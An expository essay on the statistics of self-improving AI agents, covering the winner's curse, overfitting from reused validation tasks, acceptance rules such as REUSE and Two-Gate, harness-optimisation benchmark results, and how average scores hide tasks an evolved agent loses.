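Suppose 80 equally good candidates each attempt 60 tasks, with a one-half probability of solving any given task. Each candidate's score has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/60}$, or about 6.5 percentage points. The highest of 80 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.43 standard deviations above the mean, or about 16 points here. The top scorer therefore gets about 66% on the benchmark but would solve only 50% of new tasks. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Quadrupling the benchmark to 240 tasks only halves the gap, to about 8 points, while testing 800 candidates on the original 60 tasks would raise it only to about 20 points.

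The calculation assumes that every attempt is an independent coin toss. Real candidates share a model and most of their code, so they tend to solve the same tasks. If every candidate solves the 20 easiest of the 60 tasks, none solves the 20 hardest, and only the other 20 are coin tosses, the average is still 50%, but the best candidate looks only about 9 points better than it is. If all candidates succeeded and failed on exactly the same tasks, they would tie, and there would be no winner's curse.

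Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that allows for such shared errors and for real differences between candidates. On fresh tasks, the measured gain of the best of *K* candidates exceeds its true gain by an average of

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K, \qquad \sigma^2 = s^2 + e^2, \qquad h^2 = \frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}$$

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects, *e* is the standard deviation of the error specific to each candidate, and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of *K* standard normal draws. Errors that all candidates share average out to zero. With *s* = 0 and *e* = 6.5 points, the formula gives the 16 points above. If *s* is also 6.5 points, the highest-scoring of 80 candidates appears 22 points better than the average candidate but is actually 11 points better.

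The acceptance rule also biases scores upward, because it discards candidates that scored badly by chance. A candidate that is one standard error worse than the incumbent still scores higher 16% of the time. In those cases the measured gain averages about half a standard error, so the score overstates the change by about one and a half standard errors. This bias matters because most proposals don't improve on the incumbent. Hu and Tang let small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for classifying questions, sorting bank customers' requests and solving school mathematics problems. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the incumbent.

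In each round of these experiments, the model wrote four new instructions, and the system kept the best one if it scored higher than the current instruction on a fixed set of selection tasks. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 held-out tasks. In preregistered runs, the final score on the selection tasks exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection tasks, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Held-out accuracy often improved even when the scores were inflated. On question classification, the smaller model gained 13.7 held-out points with 16 selection tasks and 24.2 with 256. On the mathematics problems, no version of the method gained more than 3.1 points.

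Validation scores also overstated the improvement from GEPA, an established prompt optimiser. With 16 validation tasks and 1,000 evaluations, its validation score on question classification rose by 38.8 points, but the real improvement was 19.2 points. On the bank requests, the score rose by 18.8 points, but the real improvement was 1.2 points.

### Why reusing the same tasks is worse than using them once

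A search can overfit more when it can respond to earlier scores. For example, if a contestant who knows none of the answers to a quiz with 60 yes-or-no questions writes 61 random answer sheets in advance, the best one scores about 65%. A second contestant, who also knows none of the answers, hands in one sheet, then changes one answer at a time and checks the score after each change. If the score goes up, the new answer is right, and if it goes down, the old one was. After 61 scores, this contestant has a perfect sheet. Both contestants would get 50% on average on a new quiz.

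*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng et al., 2026) distinguishes three ways a useless change can pass validation. First, picking the best of several candidates within a round favours those that scored well by luck. Second, testing over many rounds gives useless changes more chances to pass by luck. These two problems would arise even with fresh tasks every round, and standard corrections for multiple comparisons handle them. The third arises only when validation tasks are reused. Once earlier results on these tasks influence later proposals, the proposals depend on the tasks, but the usual statistical tests assume they are independent.

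Adaptive data analysis is the branch of statistics that studies this problem. Its main positive result, from work by Dwork and colleagues in 2015, is that analysts can safely use a held-out set to answer many questions, choosing each in light of earlier answers, if a mechanism limits how much information the answers reveal. One approach is differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single data point has much influence on an answer. Another is to keep the answers short. Blum and Hardt's Ladder, designed for machine-learning leaderboards and published the same year, releases a new score only when a submission improves significantly on the best so far, as Sun and colleagues summarise it. The second contestant's trick would fail, because changing one answer in a submission moves the score too little to trigger a release.

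*VERSE* (2026), which describes an optimiser for agent harnesses, applies the same principle by counting the possible feedback. For a candidate fixed before anyone sees the validation results, the chance that its score on *n* tasks exceeds its true solve rate by ε or more is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, a standard bound called Hoeffding's inequality. If the feedback over a whole search can take only *N* different forms, the search can end in at most *N* different candidates, once its random choices are fixed. Adding up the chances for all *N* shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

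$$\text{overstatement} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 1,000 validation tasks, 80 rounds and 95% confidence, the limits are as follows.

| What the search learns from the validation tasks | Largest overstatement |
|---|---|
| Nothing until the end, when it picks the best of 80 fixed candidates | 6 points |
| Which rounds led to an acceptance, with at most five acceptances | 10 points |
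| Accept or reject after every round | 17 points |
| The exact score after every round | 53 points |

These are worst cases, and Sun and colleagues note that studies of benchmark reuse often find less overfitting than the theory allows. A language model that proposes a better editing tool is not trying to decode the validation set. But with 60 tasks, the limit for accept-or-reject feedback rises to 70 points, so the theory guarantees almost nothing for benchmarks of the size often used for coding agents. Many systems also return full logs of failed attempts, which contain far more information than a score.

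Some developers read those logs on purpose. Osinga, an engineer on the coding agent goose, treats the public leaderboard as a noisy measure and looks instead for patterns in the tasks where goose gets stuck. By the counting argument, this practice carries a higher risk of overfitting, so engineers have to guard against it by judging which failures would also occur outside the benchmark.

Sun and colleagues turn the counting argument into an acceptance rule called REUSE. The search learns only which candidate, if any, won promotion. Each comparison gets a share of the total error allowance α, and the share depends on the round *t*, the number of earlier promotions *p* and the number of candidates per round *K*:

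$$\text{share} = \frac{1}{t(t+1)} \cdot \frac{1}{(p+1)(p+2)} \cdot \frac{\alpha}{K N}, \qquad N = K^p \binom{t-1}{p}$$

Here *N* is the number of ways the earlier promotions could have gone. The binomial coefficient counts the possible choices of rounds, and $K^p$ counts the possible winners in those rounds. Dividing by *K* once more accounts for the candidates in the current round. The first two fractions ensure that the shares add up to at most α. Then, with probability at least 1 − α, every promotion in the run is a real improvement on the task distribution.

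This certainty requires many tasks. With α = 5% and eight candidates per round, the allowance for one comparison falls from about 0.0016 in the first round to less than one in a quadrillion in round 100 after three promotions. If two versions disagree on a tenth of 2,000 tasks, the smallest improvement that REUSE reliably detects grows from 2.7 points to 6.0 between those rounds. On a 60-task benchmark, the same rate of disagreement leaves only six tasks to compare. A candidate no better than the incumbent would win all six one time in 64. That exceeds even the first-round allowance, so REUSE would reject a candidate that won all six.

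Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a model that proposed changes to a program for predicting forest cover. Over 30 runs with 2,000 evaluation examples, a simple rule that accepted the best positive result made about 390 promotions, 75 of which brought no real improvement, while REUSE made no false promotions. Yet the final systems had nearly the same true gains, 7.04 points under the simple rule and 7.02 under REUSE. Hu and Tang likewise found that none of their stricter acceptance rules reliably beat simple acceptance over whole runs. They suggest that a system that scored well by luck may be hard to beat on the same tasks, which would block some harmful changes without any statistical test.

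An unbiased estimate of total progress requires less evaluation than a guarantee for each step. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 tasks never used for selection. This used a tenth of their 16-task loop's evaluation budget and removed the average bias, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) freezes each candidate and then collects a fresh sample of tasks for it. This makes ordinary tests valid again, but every new candidate requires new tasks.

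### What an agent can become by modifying itself

Counting feedback limits what a search can learn about its validation tasks. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, limit instead the range of agents that the search could produce. They treat an agent as a learner that picks a predictor, meaning a rule that assigns one of two labels to each input, from a class *H* of available predictors. A self-modification can change *H* itself, for instance by adding a memory or a planning step. If *u* is the utility the agent uses to decide on changes, the set it can reach is the union of every class that could appear along the way:

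$$\mathcal{G}_{\text{reach}}(u) = \bigcup_{H' \text{ reachable under } u} H'$$

Wang and colleagues measure capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a set of predictors can label in every possible way. They prove that the reachable set is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. Learnable means that some method, given enough examples, comes as close as desired to the performance of the best predictor in the set, with any chosen confidence below 100%. The number of examples needed must not depend on how the data are distributed. Both directions of the theorem follow from classical results in learning theory, and Wang and colleagues' contribution is to apply those results to the reachable set.

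Their example is a learner that labels points between −1 and 1 by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree *d* can change sign at most *d* times, so polynomials of that degree can produce every possible labelling of any *d* + 1 points, but not of any larger set. The learner may raise the degree by one whenever this increases its utility on the available data. If the degree is capped, the set of predictors it can reach stays bounded. Without a cap, it can keep raising the degree until the polynomial fits every example. Twenty points with random labels need at most degree 19, and the resulting polynomial scores 100% on them and 50% on new points. Switching to a different training algorithm at the same degree would not add to the set of predictors the learner can reach.

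The union matters because its capacity can be infinite even when the class at each step has a VC dimension of zero. This can happen when an agent adopts one fixed program at a time, because each class then has only one member, while the union contains every program the agent might adopt.

Wang and colleagues propose a rule with two conditions, which they call Two-Gate. Let $\hat R_V$ be a predictor's error rate on $n_v$ validation examples. The agent adopts a change only if

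$$\hat R_V(h_{\text{new}}) \le \hat R_V(h_{\text{old}}) - (2\varepsilon_V + \tau) \quad\text{and}\quad H_{\text{new}} \subseteq \mathcal{G}_K$$

where $\mathcal{G}_K$ is a set with VC dimension at most *K*, chosen before anyone looks at the validation data. The term $\varepsilon_V$ is the most by which any measured error rate in $\mathcal{G}_K$ can differ from the true one, with probability at least 1 − δ, and it is of the order of $\sqrt{(K+\ln(1/\delta))/n_v}$. The old and new error rates can each be wrong by that much, hence the factor of two. Any change that passes therefore lowers the true error rate by at least τ. Because this bound covers every predictor in $\mathcal{G}_K$ at once, the same validation set can serve for any number of rounds, even if earlier results shape later proposals, as long as the set and the thresholds stay fixed.

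If the unspecified constant in $\varepsilon_V$ is set to 1, then with *K* = 10, 1,000 validation examples and 95% confidence, a change must lower the measured error by about 23 percentage points plus τ to be accepted. An agent's harness can require far more data. There are at most about $2^{80{,}000}$ harnesses of up to 10,000 characters, so the VC dimension of that set cannot exceed about 80,000. This is finite, as it is for anything that fits in a computer's memory, so the theorem's condition holds. But if no better bound is known, the rule needs about 128 million validation tasks before it can accept a measured gain of five points. In practice, the important quantity is the size of the reachable set relative to the available data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a reliable and tight measure of capacity for agents that change several parts at once.

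The guarantees also assume that examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, which is often untrue for self-evolving agents. Bug reports from the same software project share code and testing habits, so sixty of them carry less information than sixty independent tasks. An agent with a memory influences what it sees next, and users change what they ask for. Wang and colleagues say that such cases need different mathematics, such as corrections for a known shift in the data. The results also concern the worst possible distribution. Large neural networks routinely generalise better than worst-case theory predicts, and a harness change that fixes a real fault can too.

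### Whether gains carry over to held-out tasks

*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence of real gains. In it, five language models tried to improve another agent's harness on four benchmarks, which covered office documents, web research, command-line work and general assistance. Each model made three attempts with each of three coding tools on each benchmark, for 180 runs in total. The optimising model saw detailed results on development tasks but only an average score on validation tasks, and it had no access to the test tasks. The mean gain on the test tasks was positive in all 60 combinations of model, coding tool and benchmark. In the best combination for office documents, the average test score rose from 34% to about 78%, compared with 73% for the best ready-made harness tested. On three of the benchmarks, the new harnesses also kept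 part of their gain when run with two language models not used in the search. On the fourth, the starting harness did not work at all, so any working harness counted as a gain.

In *Evo-Bench* (2026), extending the search from 24 to 48 hours steadily raised the overall scores of both models tested, with no sign of a turning point in that range.

However, much of the gain in *HarnessOpt-Bench* came from weak starting points. Three of the four initial harnesses were simple and untuned, and the fourth did not work. When the search started from the strongest harness that Ursekar and colleagues tested, the average improvement was only about one percentage point on both benchmarks where they tried this. The validation scores were also too high as estimates of test performance. In 115 of 162 runs, the final harness's test score was lower than the best validation score during the search. This may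 be partly because the two sets of tasks differed in difficulty.

Hu and Tang saw a similar pattern when a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, started from an already good instruction. In the four runs they had planned, the measured gains in loops with 16 selection tasks were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two benchmarks, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. A good starting instruction leaves few real improvements to find, but a new instruction can still score higher on a small sample by chance.

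In *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of the harness that produces the gains. They divided a small Qwen model's instructions into four parts, covering its role, strategy, action format, and rules for checking and correcting itself, and ran an optimiser on each part separately. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks described in text, optimising only the self-correction rules raised success on 134 held-out tasks from 64.2% to 76.1%. Optimising each of the other three parts made no significant difference. The successful rules were general, such as opening a closed container before taking something out and not repeating an action that had no effect.

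That result was the best of four, so the winner's curse applies to it too. Correcting for four comparisons raises the reported p-value from 0.0046 to about 0.018, which is still fairly strong evidence. Two further runs on the same part with larger budgets gained 8 and 5 points, but neither gain was significant. An improvement of 5 to 12 points fits all three runs better than the reported gain of 12.

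The same study also shows that a search can fail because its budget is too small. Splitting 64 trial runs across all four parts left 16 for each, about enough to test and confirm one change, and the optimiser adopted none. The resulting harness was identical to the original, yet it scored 65.7% and the original 64.2%, which gives a rough idea of the noise between runs.

On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the optimiser again adopted no changes, even when the whole budget went to the self-correction rules. The reported scores of 0.545 for the optimised harness and 0.518 for the original therefore come from identical harnesses. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the shopping agent had no recurring mistake that a general rule could fix. This is plausible, but they tried only one small model and one optimiser, and a stronger model might have found such a rule. This result is not a case of overfitting,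 since no change passed the test.

### Better harnesses or more attempts

A search over harnesses runs the agent many times on the same tasks, and extra attempts alone raise the success rate. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares harness evolution with simpler ways to use the same budget. It uses Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and allows five attempts per task. The table gives the average share of tasks solved by three models. In the last column, a task counts as solved if any attempt passed the benchmark's tests.

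| Method | Without access to the tests | With access to the tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the initial harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Repeated revision of one solution | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| One harness evolved for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness revised separately for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

In both settings, at least one simple method beat both forms of harness revision. The last column overstates how well methods that make several attempts would do in practice, because users rarely have a finished test suite that picks out the correct answer. The comparison also leaves out an advantage of harness evolution, which is that a better harness can be reused on later tasks once it is found, while extra attempts have to be made again for every new task.

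That advantage exists only if the improvement carries over, and here it did not. Wang and colleagues evolved harnesses on 45 of the tasks, chose among them with 10 more and tested the winners on the remaining 34. The average success rate was 63.2% both before and after. Each test task is worth about 3 percentage points, so the test could have missed a modest gain. Strong models could also already solve most tasks with the initial harness, a plain command line, whereas the Terminal-Bench agent in *HarnessOpt-Bench* started at 24%.

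Harness revision worked much better in unfamiliar games. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to work out the rules of a visual game by playing it. Letting Claude Opus 4.8 revise its harness during play raised its score from 43.3 to 77.5 under the same limit on actions, and GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2. The agents wrote tools for comparing screens and marking routes, some of which helped to solve games that no other setup had solved. Each harness was adapted to the game on which it was scored, so these results show learning within a task but not transfer to new tasks.

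A better harness can also make an agent more reliable without letting it solve many new problems. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Elicitation or Expansion?* by giving agents up to 128 attempts per test task. On LawBench, where the agent predicts criminal charges, an optimised harness raised the single-attempt success rate of a 20-billion-parameter model by 25 points. That put it 16 points ahead of a model six times larger with the original harness. With 64 attempts each, the smaller model's gain shrank to 3 points, and the larger model was 4 points ahead. Most of the improvement came from tasks that the smaller model could already solve some of the time. Kim and colleagues had optimised the harness on three text datasets, and they also tested it on three new ones. Single-attempt success rose slightly on two, but with 64 attempts the harness did worse than the original on all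 three.

Some changes did let the agent solve problems it hadn't solved before, mostly where the harness controls what information the agent obtains. On questions that require combining facts from several articles, the original harness repeated the user's question as its second search query. For one question about a film's producer, it never found the necessary article in 128 attempts. The optimised harness instead searched for the name it had just discovered, found the article 125 times and answered correctly 122 times.

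## How an average hides lost tasks

A real gain in average score can still leave many users with a worse agent, because each newly solved task offsets a newly broken one. Suppose the current agent solves 60 of 100 tasks. A candidate solves 12 of the tasks it failed but fails 7 of the tasks it solved, so the candidate scores 65 and replaces it.

Users may not meet all 100 tasks equally often. If $p_t$ is the probability of task *t*, the change in average utility is

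$$J(\text{candidate}) - J(\text{incumbent}) = \sum_t p_t\,\big[V(\text{candidate},t) - V(\text{incumbent},t)\big]$$

The benchmark gives every task the same weight, 1/100. If users encounter the 7 broken tasks three times as often as the others, the weights add up to 93 + 7 × 3 = 114, and the success rate changes by (12 − 21)/114, falling from 65% to 57%. The candidate is worse than the incumbent if users encounter each broken task more than about 1.7 times (12/7) as often as each fixed one. A larger benchmark with the same mix of tasks would only measure the 5-point gain more precisely, so it would not reveal the problem.

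### What sixteen evolved agents gained and lost

*Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) looked for such losses in four methods that evolve harnesses. AHE writes a debugging report on each task and then makes one testable change. HyperAgents can also rewrite parts of its own search procedure. A-Evolve keeps a change only if it raises the score on validation tasks, and GEPA is a prompt optimiser. Each method worked on two harnesses. The methods could edit the source code of MiniSWE, a simple coding agent, but with OpenAI's Codex they could change only what surrounds the program, such as prompts, settings and instruction files. The model was always GPT-5.4, and the tasks came from τ³-Banking (97 customer-service cases at a simulated bank) and Terminal-Bench 2 (89 command-line tasks).

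The searches produced sixteen final agents. These and the initial agents each attempted every task eight times. Wang and colleagues define reliability as the share of runs that succeed, and they count a task as covered if at least one of its eight runs succeeds. The table gives the change in reliability in percentage points and, in brackets, how many tasks the evolved agent newly covered and how many it no longer covered. AGE, in the last column, is a revised method that Wang and colleagues built after studying the other four.

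| Benchmark and harness | AHE | HyperAgents | A-Evolve | GEPA | AGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ³-Banking, MiniSWE | +5.4 (15, 4) | +5.2 (13, 10) | −1.2 (7, 6) | +0.8 (10, 6) | +6.6 (13, 2) |
| τ³-Banking, Codex | +5.9 (12, 6) | +6.6 (11, 2) | −2.2 (9, 8) | −0.8 (6, 9) | +7.9 (15, 5) |
| Terminal-Bench 2, MiniSWE | +4.4 (4, 3) | +1.8 (3, 4) | +2.1 (2, 2) | +2.7 (4, 2) | +5.9 (5, 2) |
| Terminal-Bench 2, Codex | +2.1 (5, 4) | +2.7 (2, 5) | −2.0 (1, 3) | −1.8 (2, 5) | +3.5 (3, 1) |

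With the four original methods, reliability rose for eleven of the sixteen agents and coverage rose for ten. All sixteen gained some tasks and lost others. On τ³-Banking with MiniSWE, AHE raised reliability by 5.4 points and HyperAgents by 5.2. But the AHE agent lost 4 of the 53 tasks the initial agent had covered, and the HyperAgents agent lost 10.

Some of this turnover must be due to chance. An agent that solves a task 10% of the time has a 57% chance of covering it in eight runs. Two sets of eight runs by an unchanged agent would disagree on about half of such tasks. When Wang and colleagues compared the first four passes with the last four, some of the overall differences on τ³-Banking changed direction. Losing two or three covered tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent has become worse at them.

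Larger changes are easier to trace to the agent's behaviour. The researchers read the logs for 22 cases in which the number of successes had risen or fallen sharply. In 7 of the 13 improvements, the evolved agent handled files more carefully or did dependent steps in the right order. In 7 of the 9 declines, it got an exact detail wrong or stopped before finishing the work.

On a database recovery task, the Codex agent evolved by GEPA went from no successes in eight runs to seven, because it copied a log file before trying to repair the database. The same agent fell from six successes to one on an image-rendering task. It submitted a program that relied on another file in its workspace, so the program worked when the agent checked it but failed in the test environment. The Codex agent evolved by AHE fell from five successes to none on a banking task, because it ended the conversation after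 opening a checking account, although the customer had further requests.

On test tasks not used in the search, reliability rose for ten of the sixteen agents, including seven of the eight that AHE and HyperAgents produced. All four Codex agents from A-Evolve and GEPA became less reliable. Eight of the eleven agents with higher overall reliability also cost more per trial than the agents they started from. The extra cost can still be worthwhile, as with the MiniSWE agent that AHE evolved for τ³-Banking, which cost 14% more per trial but covered more tasks in four trials than the initial agent did in eight.

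Wang and colleagues also tested the evolved agents on other benchmarks without further changes. They ran the banking agents on τ²-bench, which covers retail, airlines and telecoms. Coverage fell for seven of eight, though by no more than one point from a starting level above 96%. They ran the command-line agents on DeepSWE, which has 113 longer programming tasks, and coverage rose for seven of eight, by up to 8 points. But all four MiniSWE agents succeeded in a smaller share of their attempts there, so whether these agents improved depends on whether a user can make several attempts.

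An average over tasks can also hide conflicts between changes. HyperAgents gave MiniSWE a new tool interface and new task instructions for τ³-Banking. The interface alone raised reliability from 27.4% to 34.4%, and the instructions alone raised it to 32.0%. Together they raised it to only 32.6%, although it would have reached 39% if the gains had added up. With Codex on Terminal-Bench 2, two changes from HyperAgents each lowered reliability on their own, but the complete set of changes raised it from 69.9% to 72.6%. An acceptance rule that tests changes one at a time could accept changes that partly undo each other and reject changes that help only in combination.

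### A search that pays attention to lost tasks

The revised method, Audit-Guided Evolution (AGE), changes four steps of A-Evolve. It still picks the agent with the highest validation score to modify next, but breaks ties in favour of the agent that does worse than the initial agent on the fewest tasks. A judging model then reads what the agent did, without access to scores or hidden tests, and must separate what it observed from what it inferred. The model that writes the modification must make one coherent change, state when the change should apply and what it might make worse, and keep behaviour that already works. Finally, AGE accepts a candidate if its validation score is higher than its parent's, or if the scores are equal and the candidate is cheaper to run.

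AGE had the highest reliability in all four settings and the highest coverage, although AHE tied with it once on coverage. It lost fewer covered tasks than A-Evolve in three settings and the same number in the fourth. Its agents also cost less to run than the initial ones in three settings.

These results are encouraging, but AGE still lost between one and five covered tasks in each setting. It also still ranks agents mainly by their mean score and uses lost tasks only to break ties. Ties are probably common, because running 20 validation tasks once each allows only 21 different scores. AGE introduces all four changes together, so its advantage over A-Evolve could come from better diagnosis and editing rather than from attention to lost tasks. The comparison also uses only one search per method in each setting.

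### How much gain makes up for how much loss

Cai and colleagues work out how much a candidate must gain on the incumbent's failures to make up for any losses elsewhere. Let ψ(*t*) be the probability that the incumbent fails task *t*, and let *Z* be its average over the task distribution, which is the incumbent's failure rate. A task that the incumbent solves 70% of the time counts as 30% failed and 70% retained. If *g(t)* is the candidate's expected score on task *t* minus the incumbent's, the change in average utility splits exactly into two parts:

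$$J(\text{candidate}) - J(\text{incumbent}) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_t[\psi(t)\,g(t)]}_{\text{failed tasks: } L} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_t[(1-\psi(t))\,g(t)]}_{\text{retained tasks}}$$

Let *D* be the average size of the change on retained tasks, ignoring whether each change is up or down. At worst, every change on these tasks is a loss, and the second part then equals −(1 − *Z*)*D*. So if *L* is at least λ and *D* is at most δ,

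$$J(\text{candidate}) - J(\text{incumbent}) \;\ge\; \lambda - (1-Z)\,\delta$$

The candidate is certain to be better if λ > (1 − *Z*)δ. Suppose the incumbent fails 40% of the time, so *Z* = 0.4, and both λ and δ are 0.05. The guaranteed gain is 0.05 − 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.02, or two percentage points. Failed tasks make up 40% of the total, so success on them has to rise by an average of 12.5 points for *L* to reach 0.05.

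In the example of the 100 tasks, *L* is 0.12. The candidate breaks 7 of the 60 retained tasks, so *D* is 7/60 and the loss is 0.6 × 7/60 = 0.07. Subtracting this loss from *L* gives the gain of 0.05. With the users' weights, *L* falls to about 0.11 and the loss rises to about 0.18, so the condition fails.

A real system has only estimates of these quantities. Cai and colleagues therefore propose an acceptance rule that adopts a candidate if the estimate of *L* is at least a threshold τ, the estimate of *D* is at most δ, and the following margin is positive:

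$$\text{margin} = \tau - \varepsilon_L - (1 - \hat Z + \varepsilon_Z)(\delta + \varepsilon_D)$$

Here $\hat Z$ is the estimated failure rate, and each ε is the largest error to expect in one of the three estimates at a chosen level of confidence. If τ and δ are 0.05, $\hat Z$ is 0.4 and each ε is 0.01, the margin is 0.05 − 0.01 − 0.61 × 0.06, or about 0.003. The estimation errors therefore reduce the guaranteed gain from two percentage points to about a third of one.

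Cai and colleagues call this rule Two-Gate. Wang, Dorchen and Jin gave the same name to their capacity rule, which guards against overfitting but does not separately limit lost tasks.

On a small benchmark, the new rule can be too strict to use. With 60 reference tasks and 95% confidence, the estimated failure rate can be off by about 18 points. If the failure rate is 40%, the error allowances in the margin then add up to more than 0.6. But *L* cannot exceed 0.4 even if the candidate fixes every failure, so the rule would reject a perfect agent.

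Cai and colleagues tried a related rule on DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming problems. A language model wrote 288 modified versions of an agent that solves such problems. The researchers applied the rule to each version's results on 48 validation tasks, and only two were accepted. They then ran the modified versions three times on separate tasks, and 95 appeared to meet the target. One rejected version succeeded in 89 of 168 runs, compared with 56 for the original agent.

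The experiment targeted λ = 0.05 and δ = 0.50. Those values guarantee a gain only if the incumbent fails more than 90% of the time, so some of the 95 may not have been improvements. Even so, the rule rejected at least one large, well-supported gain for lack of evidence.

The guarantee extends to many rounds if the builders divide a total error allowance β among them. With probability at least 1 − β, the final agent's average utility then exceeds the first agent's by at least the sum of the margins of all adopted changes, even if later candidates depend on earlier results. After each adoption, however, the system has to collect new reference tasks, because the old records show which tasks the previous agent failed. Since average utility cannot exceed 1, an agent that starts at 0.6 and gains at least 0.02 each time can adopt at most twenty changes.

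This guarantee covers only the total, not any particular task. The rule compares each candidate with its immediate predecessor, so a series of small losses, each allowed by the rule, can leave a later agent unable to solve a task that the first agent solved. AGE's tie-break compares agents with the initial agent, which can reveal such gradual losses on AGE's validation tasks.

### Where the rule can accept nothing more

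As an agent improves, its remaining failures offer less to gain, while the allowance for losses on retained tasks stays in place. The gain on failed tasks cannot exceed 1 − *J*, the distance to a perfect score. The rule therefore cannot accept any further change unless

$$J(\text{incumbent}) < 1 - (1-Z)\,\delta - \varepsilon_\Sigma$$

where $\varepsilon_\Sigma$ combines the errors in estimating scores, retained-task changes and the failure rate. Suppose the incumbent either always solves or always fails each task, so that *J* = 1 − *Z*. With δ = 0.05 and perfect measurement, the ceiling is a success rate of about 95%. If $\varepsilon_\Sigma$ is also 0.05, it drops to about 90%.

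Real improvements are still possible above this ceiling, but the rule rejects them because it treats the whole allowance δ as a loss, even if the candidate breaks nothing. It also counts improvements on retained tasks as changes. If the incumbent solves a task 70% of the time and the candidate always solves it, *D* goes up, which makes the candidate harder to accept.

Cai and colleagues' second rule, Measured-margin, replaces the allowance with the candidate's own measured losses on retained tasks. With the same data and matching limits, it accepts every change that the first rule accepts and some that the first rule rejects. It still needs many runs near a perfect score, where any remaining gain is small and measurement error makes it hard to distinguish from a small loss. Cai and colleagues prove that in the worst case, with the failure rate held fixed, the number of runs grows at least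 in inverse proportion to the distance to a perfect score, 1 − *J*. This bound applies to any validation procedure with the same protection against false acceptance, including one that chooses its tasks as it goes.

These guarantees all concern the measured score. Cai and colleagues show that if the score of every possible output is within ε of its true worth, a guaranteed gain of γ in the score implies a true gain of at least γ − 2ε. This helps little with pass-or-fail tests. If a test suite passes a worthless patch, the patch scores 1 when its true worth is 0, so ε is 1 and the bound no longer guarantees any true gain.

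### Who decides how much each task counts

The theory starts from the distribution of tasks that users bring, but a benchmark has its own distribution. If a benchmark contains forty bug fixes and ten documentation requests, an equal-weighted average counts bug fixes four times as much as documentation. The people who collect the tasks in effect choose these weights, even if they don't mean to.

A mismatch in weights can easily cancel a small gain. Suppose that, for every agent the search might adopt, average utility on the benchmark differs from average utility in real use by at most η. A comparison of two agents can then be off by as much as 2η, so Cai and colleagues subtract 2η from the guaranteed gain. The gain of 0.02 is guaranteed to remain positive in real use only if η is below 0.01. In the example of the 100 tasks, the new weights changed success rates by much more than that, raising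 the incumbent's from 60% to 65% and lowering the candidate's from 65% to 57%.

Builders can weight tasks by how often they appear in usage records, but this is also a judgement. A bank's customers may check balances a thousand times for every fraud report, and few people would want an agent that gets slightly better at checking balances by failing at fraud reports. People also learn what to ask for, so tasks that the current agent always fails may hardly appear in the records. Different users bring different tasks, so choosing a single set of weights means choosing whose tasks count most.

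Unequal weights make the score noisier, too. If 7 of 100 tasks count three times as much as the rest, and all results are equally variable, the weighted mean is about as precise as an unweighted mean of 83 tasks. Giving very large weights to rare but important tasks reduces precision much further, because a few results then determine most of the score.

No choice of weights helps with tasks that the benchmark leaves out. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, treats this problem as a game between an evaluator and a company that develops a model. In this game, each task has a weight for its relevance to society, such as how often people encounter it, and the evaluator knows only some of the tasks. The evaluator announces how it will choose and score tasks, and the developer then picks the model that will score best.

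If the evaluator always uses a fixed, published set of tasks, the developer has no reason to improve on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that for any such set and any scoring rule that responds to performance, some tasks and weights make the developer's best choice worse for society than another available model. This holds even when no test question leaks and the developer truly improves on the published tasks. They prove only that this can happen, and do not estimate how large the loss would be for a typical benchmark.

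One proposed remedy is to draw test tasks at random from a private set. A developer that does not know which tasks will appear does best by improving on all the tasks it thinks likely. If scores run from 0 to 1, the loss to society is at most four times the distance between the developer's expectations and the true weights. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two assign to any group of tasks.

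But each published test reveals some of the private tasks, and developers can learn to anticipate the rest. In one version of the game with 1,000 possible tasks, the upper limit on the loss reaches 36 points after the evaluator reveals 100 of them. Revealing fewer tasks slows this down but makes each score noisier. Truong and colleagues therefore argue that evaluators must keep adding kinds of tasks they had missed.

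This remedy carries over only partly to self-evolving agents. In the game, private tests work because the developer can anticipate tasks that might appear, including some the evaluator does not know. An acceptance rule keeps whatever scores well on the tasks it draws. Drawing them at random from a fixed pool can reduce overfitting to particular tasks, but it adds no pressure to do well on tasks outside the pool. The model that proposes changes might come up with such tasks itself, but handling them well would not affect which changes the rule accepts. Coverage improves only when someone adds new kinds of tasks, for instance from users' complaints.

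### What the alternatives to the mean give up

One alternative is to divide the tasks into groups and score an agent by its worst group. Gains in some groups could then no longer offset a collapse in another. But this score rises only when the worst group improves, so a candidate that gains 20 points in four groups and nothing in the weakest gets no credit.

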